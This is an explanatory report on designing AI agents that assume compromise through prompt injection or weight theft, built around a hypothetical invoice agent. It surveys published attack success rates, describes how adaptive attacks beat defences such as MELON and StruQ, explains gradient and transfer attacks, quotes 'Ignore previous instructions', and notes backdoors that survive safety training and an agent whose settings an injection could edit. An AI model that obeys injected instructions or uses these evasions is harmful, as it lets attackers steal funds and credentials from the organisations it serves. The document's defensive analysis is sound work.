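# Security design for AI agents that may be hijacked through prompt injection or weight theft

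## What an AI agent consists of and how it can be taken over

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools in a loop. The model produces text, and ordinary software around it reads part of that text as a request, such as to search a database or send a message. The software carries out the request and puts the result into the model's next input. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines agents similarly in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out that the term is not settled.

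Agents read text that strangers can write, and they act with the permissions of the organisation that runs them. Someone who controls the text can therefore sometimes control the agent's actions, which is called prompt injection. The model is also a file that a thief can copy and study. Because no known defence reliably stops prompt injection, some designers assume that any running copy of an agent may already be under an attacker's control, and they build the surrounding system to limit how much damage it can do and for how long.

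### The parts of an agent, and one invoice's way through them

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to help pay its suppliers. It runs 200 instances of the agent, each a running copy with its own context, credentials and working files. Each instance reads suppliers' emails and PDF invoices, looks up the matching orders, prepares payments, and keeps notes on suppliers, which the other instances can read.

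Every instance uses the same model, with the same weights (the learned numbers that make it up), running either on the company's own servers or on a provider's. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. The context is the text the model processes to produce its next output. Tools are functions the harness can run on request, here a mail reader, a PDF converter, an order lookup and a payment form. Most need a credential, which is a key, token or password that lets its holder use a service. Memory is information the harness saves outside the context and reads back in later sessions. The supplier notes are also shared context, because more than one instance can read them. All of this runs on a host machine with an operating system, a disk and a network connection.

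One invoice passes through these parts as follows.

1. An email arrives from a supplier. The harness gives it to a free instance and builds the first prompt out of the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the existing notes on this supplier, and the text of the email.
2. The model outputs a request to open the attachment. The harness recognises the request, runs the PDF converter on the host machine, and adds the extracted text to the context.
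3. The model outputs an order lookup, using the order number on the invoice. The harness attaches the database credential, sends the query, and adds the order record to the context.
4. The model outputs a payment draft with a payee, an account number and an amount. The harness files the draft with the payments system under another credential. A clerk approves large payments, and small ones go straight through.
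5. The model outputs a note, perhaps that the supplier has a new billing address. The harness saves it to the shared notes, clears the context, and fetches the next email.

By the fourth step, the context contains text from the company, the tool makers, the supplier and earlier instances. The supplier's text is untrusted, meaning that someone other than the agent's operator or user could have written or altered it. The notes are also suspect, because earlier instances wrote them after reading other emails.

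### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and enters the text. In the indirect form, as NIST defines it, a third party plants the text in something the model will read later, such as a web page or a document, and the user is often the victim. An instance is hijacked when an attacker chooses some or all of its actions.

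*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chat and code-completion tools. An attacker could leave text on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, or email it to an assistant that processes mail automatically. Bing's sidebar picked up instructions on a web page even when they were invisible to human readers. For the invoice agent, nearly all of the danger is indirect, because suppliers and anyone else who knows the accounts department's email address can put text into its context without being its users.

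It is easier to see why prompt injection works by comparing it with an older flaw, SQL injection (SQL is the language of database commands). A vulnerable website inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database command, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can get the database to execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a gap in it, such as "find all orders whose supplier is ___", and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for the gap. The database has already fixed the command's structure, so nothing in the visitor's text can change it.

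A language model's input has no such gap. The harness joins instructions, tool descriptions, notes and email into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model uses the whole sequence to predict the next token. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security professionals against treating the two flaws as the same for this reason. Developers mark the boundaries between the company's text and everyone else's, and they train models to give the company's instructions priority. But the marks are tokens in the same sequence, and the training gives the model only a tendency that holds most of the time, at a rate that has to be measured.

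David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program with higher privileges than their own into acting on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack rather than wait for a cure. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

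Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that training a model to ignore every instruction that arrives as data would cause difficulties even if the training worked perfectly. One difficulty is that agents need to follow some of the text they come across. Tool documentation contains instructions for using the tool, and a software ticket may refer the agent to another ticket that it has to read first. A supplier may also send the invoice agent an honest request, such as "please set the attached credit note against last month's invoice".

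The other difficulty is that data can steer a model without containing any instructions. Suppose a forged PDF states the wrong account number. A model that follows no instructions from the PDF would still copy that number into the payment draft, because copying the number is its job. Christodorescu and colleagues argue from first principles that if a model acts on data, its outputs must reflect the data's influence. So a complete defense against prompt injection would still leave the company exposed to ordinary invoice fraud.

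### Weight theft

In a report on weight theft, RAND, an American research organisation, describes a model's weights as the learnable parameters that encode its core capabilities. Weight theft is the copying of these parameters without the owner's permission, and whoever has them can run an exact copy of the model. According to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary of the report by the law firm Hogan Lovells, RAND identified 38 distinct attack vectors in nine categories, including running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials.

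A provider that hosts its own model can watch how people use it and close accounts, but it can't do this for a stolen copy. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that with openly published weights those safeguards are "effectively meaningless", since anyone can bypass them on their own hardware. A thief can do the same with stolen weights.

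The thief becomes a white-box attacker but gains no control over the company's 200 instances, which keep running as before. A white-box attacker has the weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. The thief can therefore search for effective injections on the private copy before sending any email. A company that builds its agent on an open-weight model faces white-box attackers from the first day, without any theft.

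Three other kinds of attack are easy to confuse with weight theft, and they call for different remedies.

An attacker with stolen credentials can use a model without copying its weights. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes a case of this, known as LLMjacking. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. It logged more than 127,000 external requests, many of them probes for model endpoints or attempts to use stolen keys. One group sent the decoy its entire working prompt, which directed the model to find and break into new targets for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The owner of a hijacked service pays for the computing but can end the abuse by revoking the key or closing the endpoint, and neither step would stop an attacker who has copied the weights.

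An attacker can also imitate a model by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. The imitation resembles the original but isn't identical, so an injection that works on the imitation may fail on the real agent. Queries can also recover some of the model's actual parameters, which NIST calls model extraction. NIST cites work that recovered the projection layer of commercial models (up to symmetries) and the models' previously unknown internal dimensions, but one layer is not enough to run a model.

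Tampering with a model's weights requires write access, while stealing them requires only read access. Someone who alters the weights before the company installs them can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. NIST classifies this as model poisoning and cites research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training. Reinstalling a verified copy of the weights undoes tampering but doesn't remedy theft, because the thief still has an identical copy.

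### What an attacker would want from the invoice agent

Greshake and colleagues sorted the threats from indirect injection into information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. The invoice agent has something to offer under every heading:

- a payment to the attacker's account, by way of changed bank details, an invented supplier, or an old invoice paid twice;
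- order prices, other suppliers' bank details, and the names of the people who approve payments, all useful for the next fraud;
- the credentials for the mailbox, the order database and the payments system, which may work from outside the company until someone revokes them;
- a way from the host machine into the rest of the company's network, and to the weights if the company stores them there;
- a false entry in the shared notes, which outlasts the session and reaches the other instances;
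- a misleading summary in front of the clerk who approves large payments;
- a trusted sender's address, if the company lets the agent answer emails, from which an injection could spread to the suppliers' own agents like a computer worm;
- a standstill, since an injected prompt can occupy a model with pointless work while real invoices go unpaid.

The blast radius of an instance is everything an attacker can read, change or send through it once they have hijacked it. David C suggests estimating it by imagining the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

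### Assuming that the agent is compromised

The idea of assuming that a system is already compromised comes from network security. Defenders of office networks long put most of their effort into the firewall between the network and the internet, and computers inside tended to trust one another. One stolen password or infected laptop could then give an attacker access to much of the network. Practitioners responded with the slogans "assume breach" and "zero trust". Under these principles, defenders plan as if an intruder is already inside, and each service checks every request, wherever it comes from.

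For an agent, the assumption is that an attacker may have chosen any output of any instance, including tool calls, their arguments and notes. NIST similarly recommends designing systems on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious actors "can and will produce malicious output". The designer has to be able to say what would happen if any one of the 200 instances were hijacked, even though on most days perhaps none are.

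The system can't pay anyone unless some part of it is still trustworthy. Security researchers call that part the trusted computing base, meaning the code and data that have to work correctly even during an attack. In the standard arrangement, as Christodorescu and colleagues describe it, an untrusted system sends requests across a boundary, and a reference monitor inside the trusted base checks each one against a written policy before anything happens. For the invoice agent, the trusted and untrusted parts would divide roughly as follows.

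| Part | Status under the assumption |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs, the context, the working files | Distrusted |
| Shared notes | Distrusted, whichever instance wrote them |
| Credentials that an instance holds | The attacker can use them while they remain valid |
| Harness code and settings that the agent's tools can change | Distrusted |
| The weights | Designers do not count on their secrecy; the stored copy must be free of tampering |
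| The monitor that checks tool calls, and its policy | Trusted, and out of the agent's reach |
| The operating system and the isolation between instances | Trusted |
| The order database and the bank details on file | Trusted, as long as no instance can alter them |
| The clerk | Trusted to decide, but open to deception |

The harness can restrain a hijacked agent, but an attacker can also exploit it. One of the 11 cases that Christodorescu and colleagues examine is Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph that could edit its own settings file. An injection could get the agent to add the attacker's commands to the list of those that ran without approval. In another case, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data out, but it ran one network command without asking, which was enough to leak secret keys.

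Attempts to prevent compromise, such as training a model to resist injections or filtering its input, lower the chance that an attack succeeds. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to writing software that is always helpful and harmless, a strategy they think fifty years of computer security have shown to be insufficient. They give the example of a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised requests 99 percent of the time. If every attempt were independent, an attacker who made *k* attempts would get at least one past the monitor with probability 1 − 0.99^*k*, which is 63 percent for 100 attempts and 95 percent for 300. Real attempts are not independent, so the figures are only an illustration, but an attacker can make many attempts because emails cost almost nothing to send. A rule in ordinary code that rejects any account number not on file will do so however many times the attacker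 tries.

None of these writers proposes abandoning prevention. Christodorescu and colleagues also want more robust models, and Frontier Model Forum recommends classifiers that flag attacks as a complement to fixed limits on tools. They disagree with current practice about what security should rely on. In most agents today, the model is part of the trusted base because its output alone determines what happens next. Christodorescu and colleagues think provable defences on top of such a probabilistic component are "perhaps impossible". Assuming that the model is compromised means removing it from the trusted base.

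Setting the right permissions for a general-purpose agent is hard because they depend on the task, and the task may be one sentence from a user with no security training. If a user asks a browser agent to comment on a software ticket and then to summarise it, the agent's permissions should change halfway through, when its context already contains untrusted text. Wiping the context and starting again would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. Permissions are also hard to define for an agent that works through clicks and keystrokes, because it is hard to write a rule about clicks that blocks payments but allows page turns.

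The invoice agent is an easier case on both counts. It has one job and a handful of named tools, so a programmer can write much of the policy in advance. For example, the agent may pay only against an open order, only up to the order's amount, and only to the account on file. But when a supplier changes banks and sends the new details by email, the message can look just like a fraudster's, and no rule about account numbers can tell the two apart. Someone at the company has to call the supplier on a number that did not come from the email.

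## How often prompt injection succeeds against current models

Treating every instance as possibly hijacked is expensive and inconvenient, and a company could skip most of that work if its model reliably ignored planted instructions. Published success rates for prompt injection range from zero to 100 percent. Much of the spread comes from differences between tests in who wrote the attacks, how many tries the attacker had, what the attacker could learn from a failed try, and which safeguards around the model were on.

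### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers often test their own defences against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

All of their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker writes several candidate texts, tries them on the defended model, scores how close each one came to success, and uses the results to write the next batch. In one version, a language model trained with reinforcement learning writes the candidates. In another, a genetic search keeps the better candidates and a language model varies them. A third uses the defended model's weights to compute which words to change, though the team found this method unreliable. More than 500 people also attacked by hand in an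 online competition.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | Every case tested |
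| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections, with agents in mind | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again on a harmless task and compares the tool calls | 95%, or 76% without knowledge of the defence |

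RPO and Circuit Breakers target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The other defenses are relevant to prompt injection. In earlier tests on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks for agents, standard attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign.

The attackers' adjustments were mostly simple. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, so the attackers presented their own action as a required step of that task. Against models trained to resist injection, they imitated the format of the developer's instructions. MELON runs the agent twice, once on the user's task and once on a summarising task, and assumes that an injection will trigger the same tool calls both times. Attackers who knew this told the model to behave differently if it was only summarising.

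Many of the texts that got past the classifiers did so because they looked like routine office policy, with no visible attempt to override instructions. This matters for the invoice agent because suppliers' legitimate emails are full of similar sentences, and a classifier strict enough to stop the malicious ones would also delay many real invoices.

These attackers had advantages that a fraudster may lack. Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit computing power, and the search against the classifiers received the classifier's confidence score after each try, which someone emailing an accounts department would not see. The team studied whether anyone could break each defence, but not the resources this would take. They also warn against comparing the rates across defences, because the benchmarks differ.

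However, results from automated attacks understate what people can do. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

### Success rates in the developers' system cards

Developers now publish prompt injection success rates in system cards, the documents that report a new model's test results. Several of them use a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which collects attacks through red-teaming challenges.

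OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports results for 1,810 Gray Swan attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. With Astra's safeguards on, an attacker had an estimated 8.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts on a scenario, compared with 27.0 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate internal test, indirect injections by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded on 0.21 percent of queries, down from 3.77 percent.

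Anthropic's figures are lower. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes July results from the Gray Swan benchmark, in which the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 0.2 percent for a single attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts. The best model from another company, Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5 percent within 15 attempts. For the newer Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Anthropic ran its agent tests on Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards it uses in production. The card also reports that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

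Anthropic's and OpenAI's results are not directly comparable. Anthropic reports a 20.0 percent attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts, while OpenAI reports 27.0 percent for the same model, so either the attacks or the test conditions must have differed. The results therefore can't establish that Anthropic's models are about four times as robust as Astra.

The kind of work an agent does can matter more than which developer built its model. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared two settings in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered that chance to 57.1 percent.

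Safeguards helped far more for a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in May, reducing the share of prompt injection attempts that succeeded from 31.5 percent to 0.5 percent, according to VentureBeat. Two months later, Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Companies may prefer a cheaper model to the best one for high-volume work such as processing invoices. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) covers Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. In coding and computer-use tests with adaptive attackers, its resistance to prompt injection largely matched that of Anthropic's larger models. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when it operated a graphical interface.

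### Why a low rate per attempt is not enough

A model that resists 999 of every 1,000 attacks can still be a poor barrier if the attacker can send many hostile documents. The calculation is the same as for the 99-percent monitor. If each document succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 0.1 percent, that chance reaches about 50 percent at 693 documents and 63 percent at 1,000.

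The published figures show how much the assumption of independence matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan rates for that model at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The table compares these and the later figures from VentureBeat and Schneier with what the formula predicts from each model's single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Predicted if independent |
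|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The formula's estimates are too high in every row, probably because an average rate combines easy cases with nearly impossible ones. Repeated tries soon succeed in the easy cases but rarely succeed in the others. In the extreme case, an attacker sends the same email 1,000 times to a system that always reacts to it in the same way. If the first copy fails, they all fail, so the chance of success stays at 0.1 percent.

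More generally, if the success probability varies from case to case, as a random quantity *P* with average *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is the average of (1 − *P*)^*n*. That average is never smaller than (1 − *p*)^*n*, because the function is convex, meaning its graph bends upward. So for an attacker who draws attempts from a fixed stock, the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

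With 1,000 hostile documents and a success rate of 0.1 percent, the company should expect one successful attack on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they are correlated, the successes will tend to cluster. All 200 instances of the invoice agent use the same weights and similar prompts, so an email that hijacks one of them will probably hijack others that read it. The company might see nothing for months and then lose control of many instances in one morning, and the quiet months would have been weak evidence about the risk.

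An attacker who learns from failure breaks the independence assumption in the opposite direction, because *p* rises from one attempt to the next and the formula no longer gives an upper bound. Nasr and colleagues' attack loop is designed to produce this rise. An attacker who has the weights can make attempts in private, so the defender may not see the failures.

### Injections on the public web

The formula also requires a value for *n*, the number of hostile documents an agent encounters. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes two scans, published in April 2026, that give a partial idea of this number for agents that browse the web. Google searched an archive of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages per month, which included blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media. The security company Forcepoint looked for live pages containing typical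 phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions".

Much of what Google found was harmless. Some authors wanted AI systems to write like a bird, and others wanted them to tell users to check the facts. The malicious instructions were meant to manipulate search results, keep agents away from content, obtain secret keys or make agents delete files. Forcepoint also found attempts at fraud, including a page with a complete PayPal transaction and step-by-step instructions for agents that can make payments. Another text appeared on many sites and seemed to be a test of which AI systems would respond.

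Google's count of malicious pages rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint noticed that different sites shared templates, which suggests that some attackers use the same tools.

These scans count attempts and do not measure how many agents followed the injected instructions. They also probably miss the attacks that Nasr and colleagues found most effective. A search for stock phrases will not find an injection that reads like office policy, and neither company scanned email, where the invoice agent gets its documents. The scans are decent evidence that the average attacker on the open web still uses crude methods, but weak evidence about an attacker who targets a particular company.

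### When more training attacks give a weaker agent

Developers also attack their own models, keep the injections that work, and train the models to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether a larger collection of injections produces a more robust agent, using two published attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, and a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B.

PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75 percent of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 percent and produced 4,282. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each set of injections, then attacked both copies with three methods that neither had seen in training. The most effective method succeeded against the copy trained on PISmith's injections in 47.5 percent of tasks, and against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5 percent.

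*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) points out that these percentages stand for 19 and 11 tasks out of only 40, which the researchers had chosen because simple attacks already worked on them when the model had no protection. Across two models and two training methods, the larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four combinations, but outside the first combination the gaps were only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. Both copies had also received some training, so the experiment does not show that training is worse than no training.

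The proposed explanation is more convincing than the headline result. An attack generator is rewarded when an injection works, so it keeps using a trick that succeeds. Both generators include measures to encourage variety, but these only measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it satisfied theirs by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Thousands of rewordings of one trick amount to little more than a single attempt, for much the same reason that the measured rates in the table above are lower than the formula predicts.

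To check this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection worked, then reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring techniques. They scored how well those techniques explained attacks from another source, from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's techniques levelled off at about 0.20, and the score for PISmith's stopped improving early or fell. The researchers' own generator, PIPETTE, reached about 0.60. It receives an extra reward for successful attacks that the known techniques do not explain.

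Agents trained with PIPETTE were much harder to hijack. Attackers with about 250 tries per task succeeded in 0 to 10 percent of the 40 difficult tasks, depending on the model. The agents also remained useful. The share of ordinary tasks Qwen3-4B completed rose slightly after PIPETTE's training, from 61.86 percent to 64.95 percent. By contrast, when the researchers trained another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to copy recorded examples of correct behaviour, its share fell from 40 percent to about 16 percent.

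### Whether better training and detection could suffice

The case for relying on the model to resist prompt injection has become much stronger since Nasr and colleagues published their results in October 2025. On Gray Swan's test, 33.6 percent of attackers with ten attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5. Less than a year later, only 2.0 percent of attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5. The set of attacks may have changed between those two results, but Opus 5 also did better than Opus 4.8 in a comparison that included both.

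The training has changed too. Nasr and colleagues criticised defences that train on a fixed set of attacks, and said that searching for new attacks during training has a better record in image recognition. OpenAI's training against GPT-Red is much closer to that approach. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-Red itself through self-play.

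Detection can stop some of the attacks that a trained model would still follow. If a detector misses 5 percent of hostile texts and the model obeys 0.2 percent of those, one hostile text in 10,000 succeeds, provided the two fail independently. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* includes a longer version of the statement, in which Cherny puts the success rate at about zero when Anthropic combines the trained model with injection probes and Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code.

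A defender can also argue that attacks are harder for real attackers than for researchers, because real attackers get little feedback and repeated attempts may expose them. Most attackers on the web also seem to be amateurs. No part of a company's security is perfect, and human employees can be deceived too, for example by forged invoices.

However, these rates are all averages over attacks that the real attacker didn't choose. An attacker who finds that 999 texts fail and one works will send the one that works. Nasr and colleagues therefore argue that a defence should be judged by the success rate of the strongest attacker who knows the defence, and that a test can show that a defence is broken but not that it is sound. The detector example also assumes that the two layers fail independently, but an adaptive attacker removes that independence by searching for a text that gets past both at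 once. Nasr and colleagues succeeded in attacking combinations of detectors, although they still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attempts.

By that standard, the new results are encouraging but incomplete. The 1,810 attacks in Astra's Gray Swan test came from challenges held in the first months of 2026, well before Astra's release, so the attackers were not targeting it. Even if attackers picked their scenarios at random, zero failures in 129 browser scenarios would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Training that searches for attacks protects mainly against the kinds of attack the search can find, a weakness that He and colleagues documented in two generators.

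The success rates leave out some attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, such as a false supplier note that causes harm weeks later. The rates would also leave out a forged account number in an invoice that contains no instructions, because it would not count as an injection.

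The developers' public statements have been more cautious than Cherny's. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1 percent success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

On this evidence, training and detection are worth using because they stop most crude attacks and make the others harder to find. But nobody has published a success rate that a company could treat as an upper limit against an attacker with time and a reason to target it. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends largely on what the agent is allowed to do. Help Net Security reports that Forcepoint's researchers consider a browser assistant low risk if it can only summarise pages, but a high-impact target if it can send emails or process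 payments. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate, one hostile document in 500 succeeds. That may result in one bad summary from the summarising assistant, but the invoice agent could make the largest payment it can send without a clerk.

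## What an attacker gains from stolen model weights

A thief who copies the weights of the invoice agent's model can practise attacks on the copy, but gains no control over the running instances. The value of the theft depends on how well those attacks work against the company's agent.

An exact copy reacts to a text as the deployed model would, provided the rest of the context is the same. The thief can test texts on it privately, and each test takes only computing time. The thief can also compute gradients, which estimate how a small change in each part of the input would affect the probability of a chosen output. There are too many possible texts to search blindly. If a model has about 100,000 different tokens and the attacker can choose 25, there are 10^125 possibilities (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025, *May I have your Attention?*). The standard gradient method, Greedy Coordinate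 Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist small changes, tries them on the model, keeps the best one and repeats. According to Nasr and colleagues, a run takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. If an attacker had to email that many test texts to an accounts department's deployed agent, the department would notice.

The thief still lacks what makes an instance useful to an attacker. The weights contain no credentials or permissions, and they don't reveal the company's standing instructions or supplier notes. The thief also has to get an instance to read their text, in this case by emailing an invoice, as any outsider could. Pandya and colleagues assume that their simulated attacker knows the whole prompt, which they call "often unrealistic".

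The argument that theft endangers running agents anyway has four premises:

1. With a private copy, an attacker can find injections that would be too slow, expensive or conspicuous to find on the live agent.
2. Those injections also work on the live agent, although the attacker doesn't know its full context.
3. The company sees few or none of the failed attempts.
4. Every instance with the same weights has the same weakness.

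If all four hold, the first hostile email the company receives may be one that works on most of its instances.

### Finding injections on a private copy

Much of the evidence comes from StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, three related ways of training a model to ignore commands in its data. Having the weights seemed at first to give attackers little help against these defenses. *SecAlign* (2024) reported that the strongest injections succeeded in 1 and 8 percent of cases in two tests, compared with 89 and 97 percent without the training.

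*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that those figures rested mainly on a single injected command, and reports higher success rates for gradient attacks adapted to the defences. Pandya and colleagues designed an attack around the model's attention, the internal values that determine how strongly each token influences the next. It succeeded in 75 percent of cases against a Mistral model with SecAlign training and in 57 percent against a Llama 3 model. Longer injected texts raised the rate to as much as 80 percent.

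*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses checkpoints, the intermediate versions of a model that developers save during training. The researchers attacked an early version that was still vulnerable, then used each result as the starting point for attacking the next version until they reached the finished model. Plain GCG succeeded on 6 percent of 50 prompts against Llama 3 with SecAlign. The checkpoint method reached up to 96 percent on models with SecAlign and up to 100 percent on models with StruQ. A thief who took only the finished weights would not have the checkpoints, but the researchers imitated them by blending the finished weights with those of the original, undefended model. The attack then worked on 18 of 20 prompts.

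Less of this work now requires an expert. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI coding agents a library of more than 30 published attack methods and let them write and test new ones. The best new method succeeded on all 50 test prompts against Meta-SecAlign-70B, while the best existing method, after tuning, succeeded on 82 percent. The computing budget was 10^18 operations, roughly an hour or two on one modern data-centre chip. The agent had developed the method on smaller, unrelated models, so the method carried over to a new target. But each attack text still had to be computed on the target's own weights, which an outsider would have to steal if the model were closed.

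An attacker may not need the weights. Nasr and colleagues broke Meta-SecAlign with a search that used no gradients, and their gradient attack did no better against the jailbreak defence RPO than their reinforcement learning attack. They generally recommend attack methods that work directly on the text.

This objection applies more to the value of gradients than to the value of a stolen copy, because a thief can also run the text-based search on the copy, without query limits or the risk of a closed account. An older experiment gives some idea of how much inside information can speed up an attacker's training. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, trained attackers against AI players in a simulated football game. The best attackers that could observe the target's internal state did as well after 5 million training steps as those without that access did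 after 50 million, and they also ended up stronger. Simulated football is very different from the tasks language models perform, so I would not assume the same tenfold difference for them.

Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can run these comparisons on Opus 5 or Astra, because only the developers have the weights. Casper and colleagues describe white-box testing as a defender's advantage because a developer can look for flaws with tools that attackers don't have. Developers lose that advantage if an attacker steals the weights.

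### Carrying them over to the deployed agent

An injection that works on the stolen copy should also work on the deployed agent if the weights and context are identical, apart from random variation in the model's output. But the thief doesn't know the agent's context, so the injection has to work across many possible contexts.

Yang and colleagues optimised a single string of text on 10 prompts and tried it on 198 others. Against Llama 3 with SecAlign, it worked on 75.3 percent of them, while a string from plain GCG worked on none. The rate was lower on prompts from a different dataset. The injected command was only to print one word, which is much easier than getting an agent to look up an order and file a believable payment. But the invoice agent's contexts probably vary less than the test prompts did, since every instance has the same job and standing instructions.

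An attacker without the exact weights can develop attacks on another model and hope they transfer. Yang and colleagues measured this transfer for injections, and *TAO-Attack* (2026) and *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) measured it for jailbreaks.

| Source | Attack developed on | Tested on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 with SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign-8B, based on Llama 3.1 | 63.9% |
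| Yang and colleagues | The same, plus five steps on the target's own weights | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 78.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Mistral or Qwen models | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0% |
| *TAO-Attack* | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% |
| *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* | Other models | GPT-4.1 | 46.67% |
| *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* | Other models | GPT-5 | 18.67% |

Attacks transfer well between closely related models but often poorly between unrelated ones. *TAO-Attack* also reports low success rates for transferred attacks on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. On GPT-4.1, a method that needs no weights succeeded 43.33 percent of the time, almost as often as the best transferred attack. An exact copy therefore helps an attacker most when the target is a closed model with no close public relative, because an attacker who has a close relative can already get most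 of the benefit without stealing anything.

### What the company would notice

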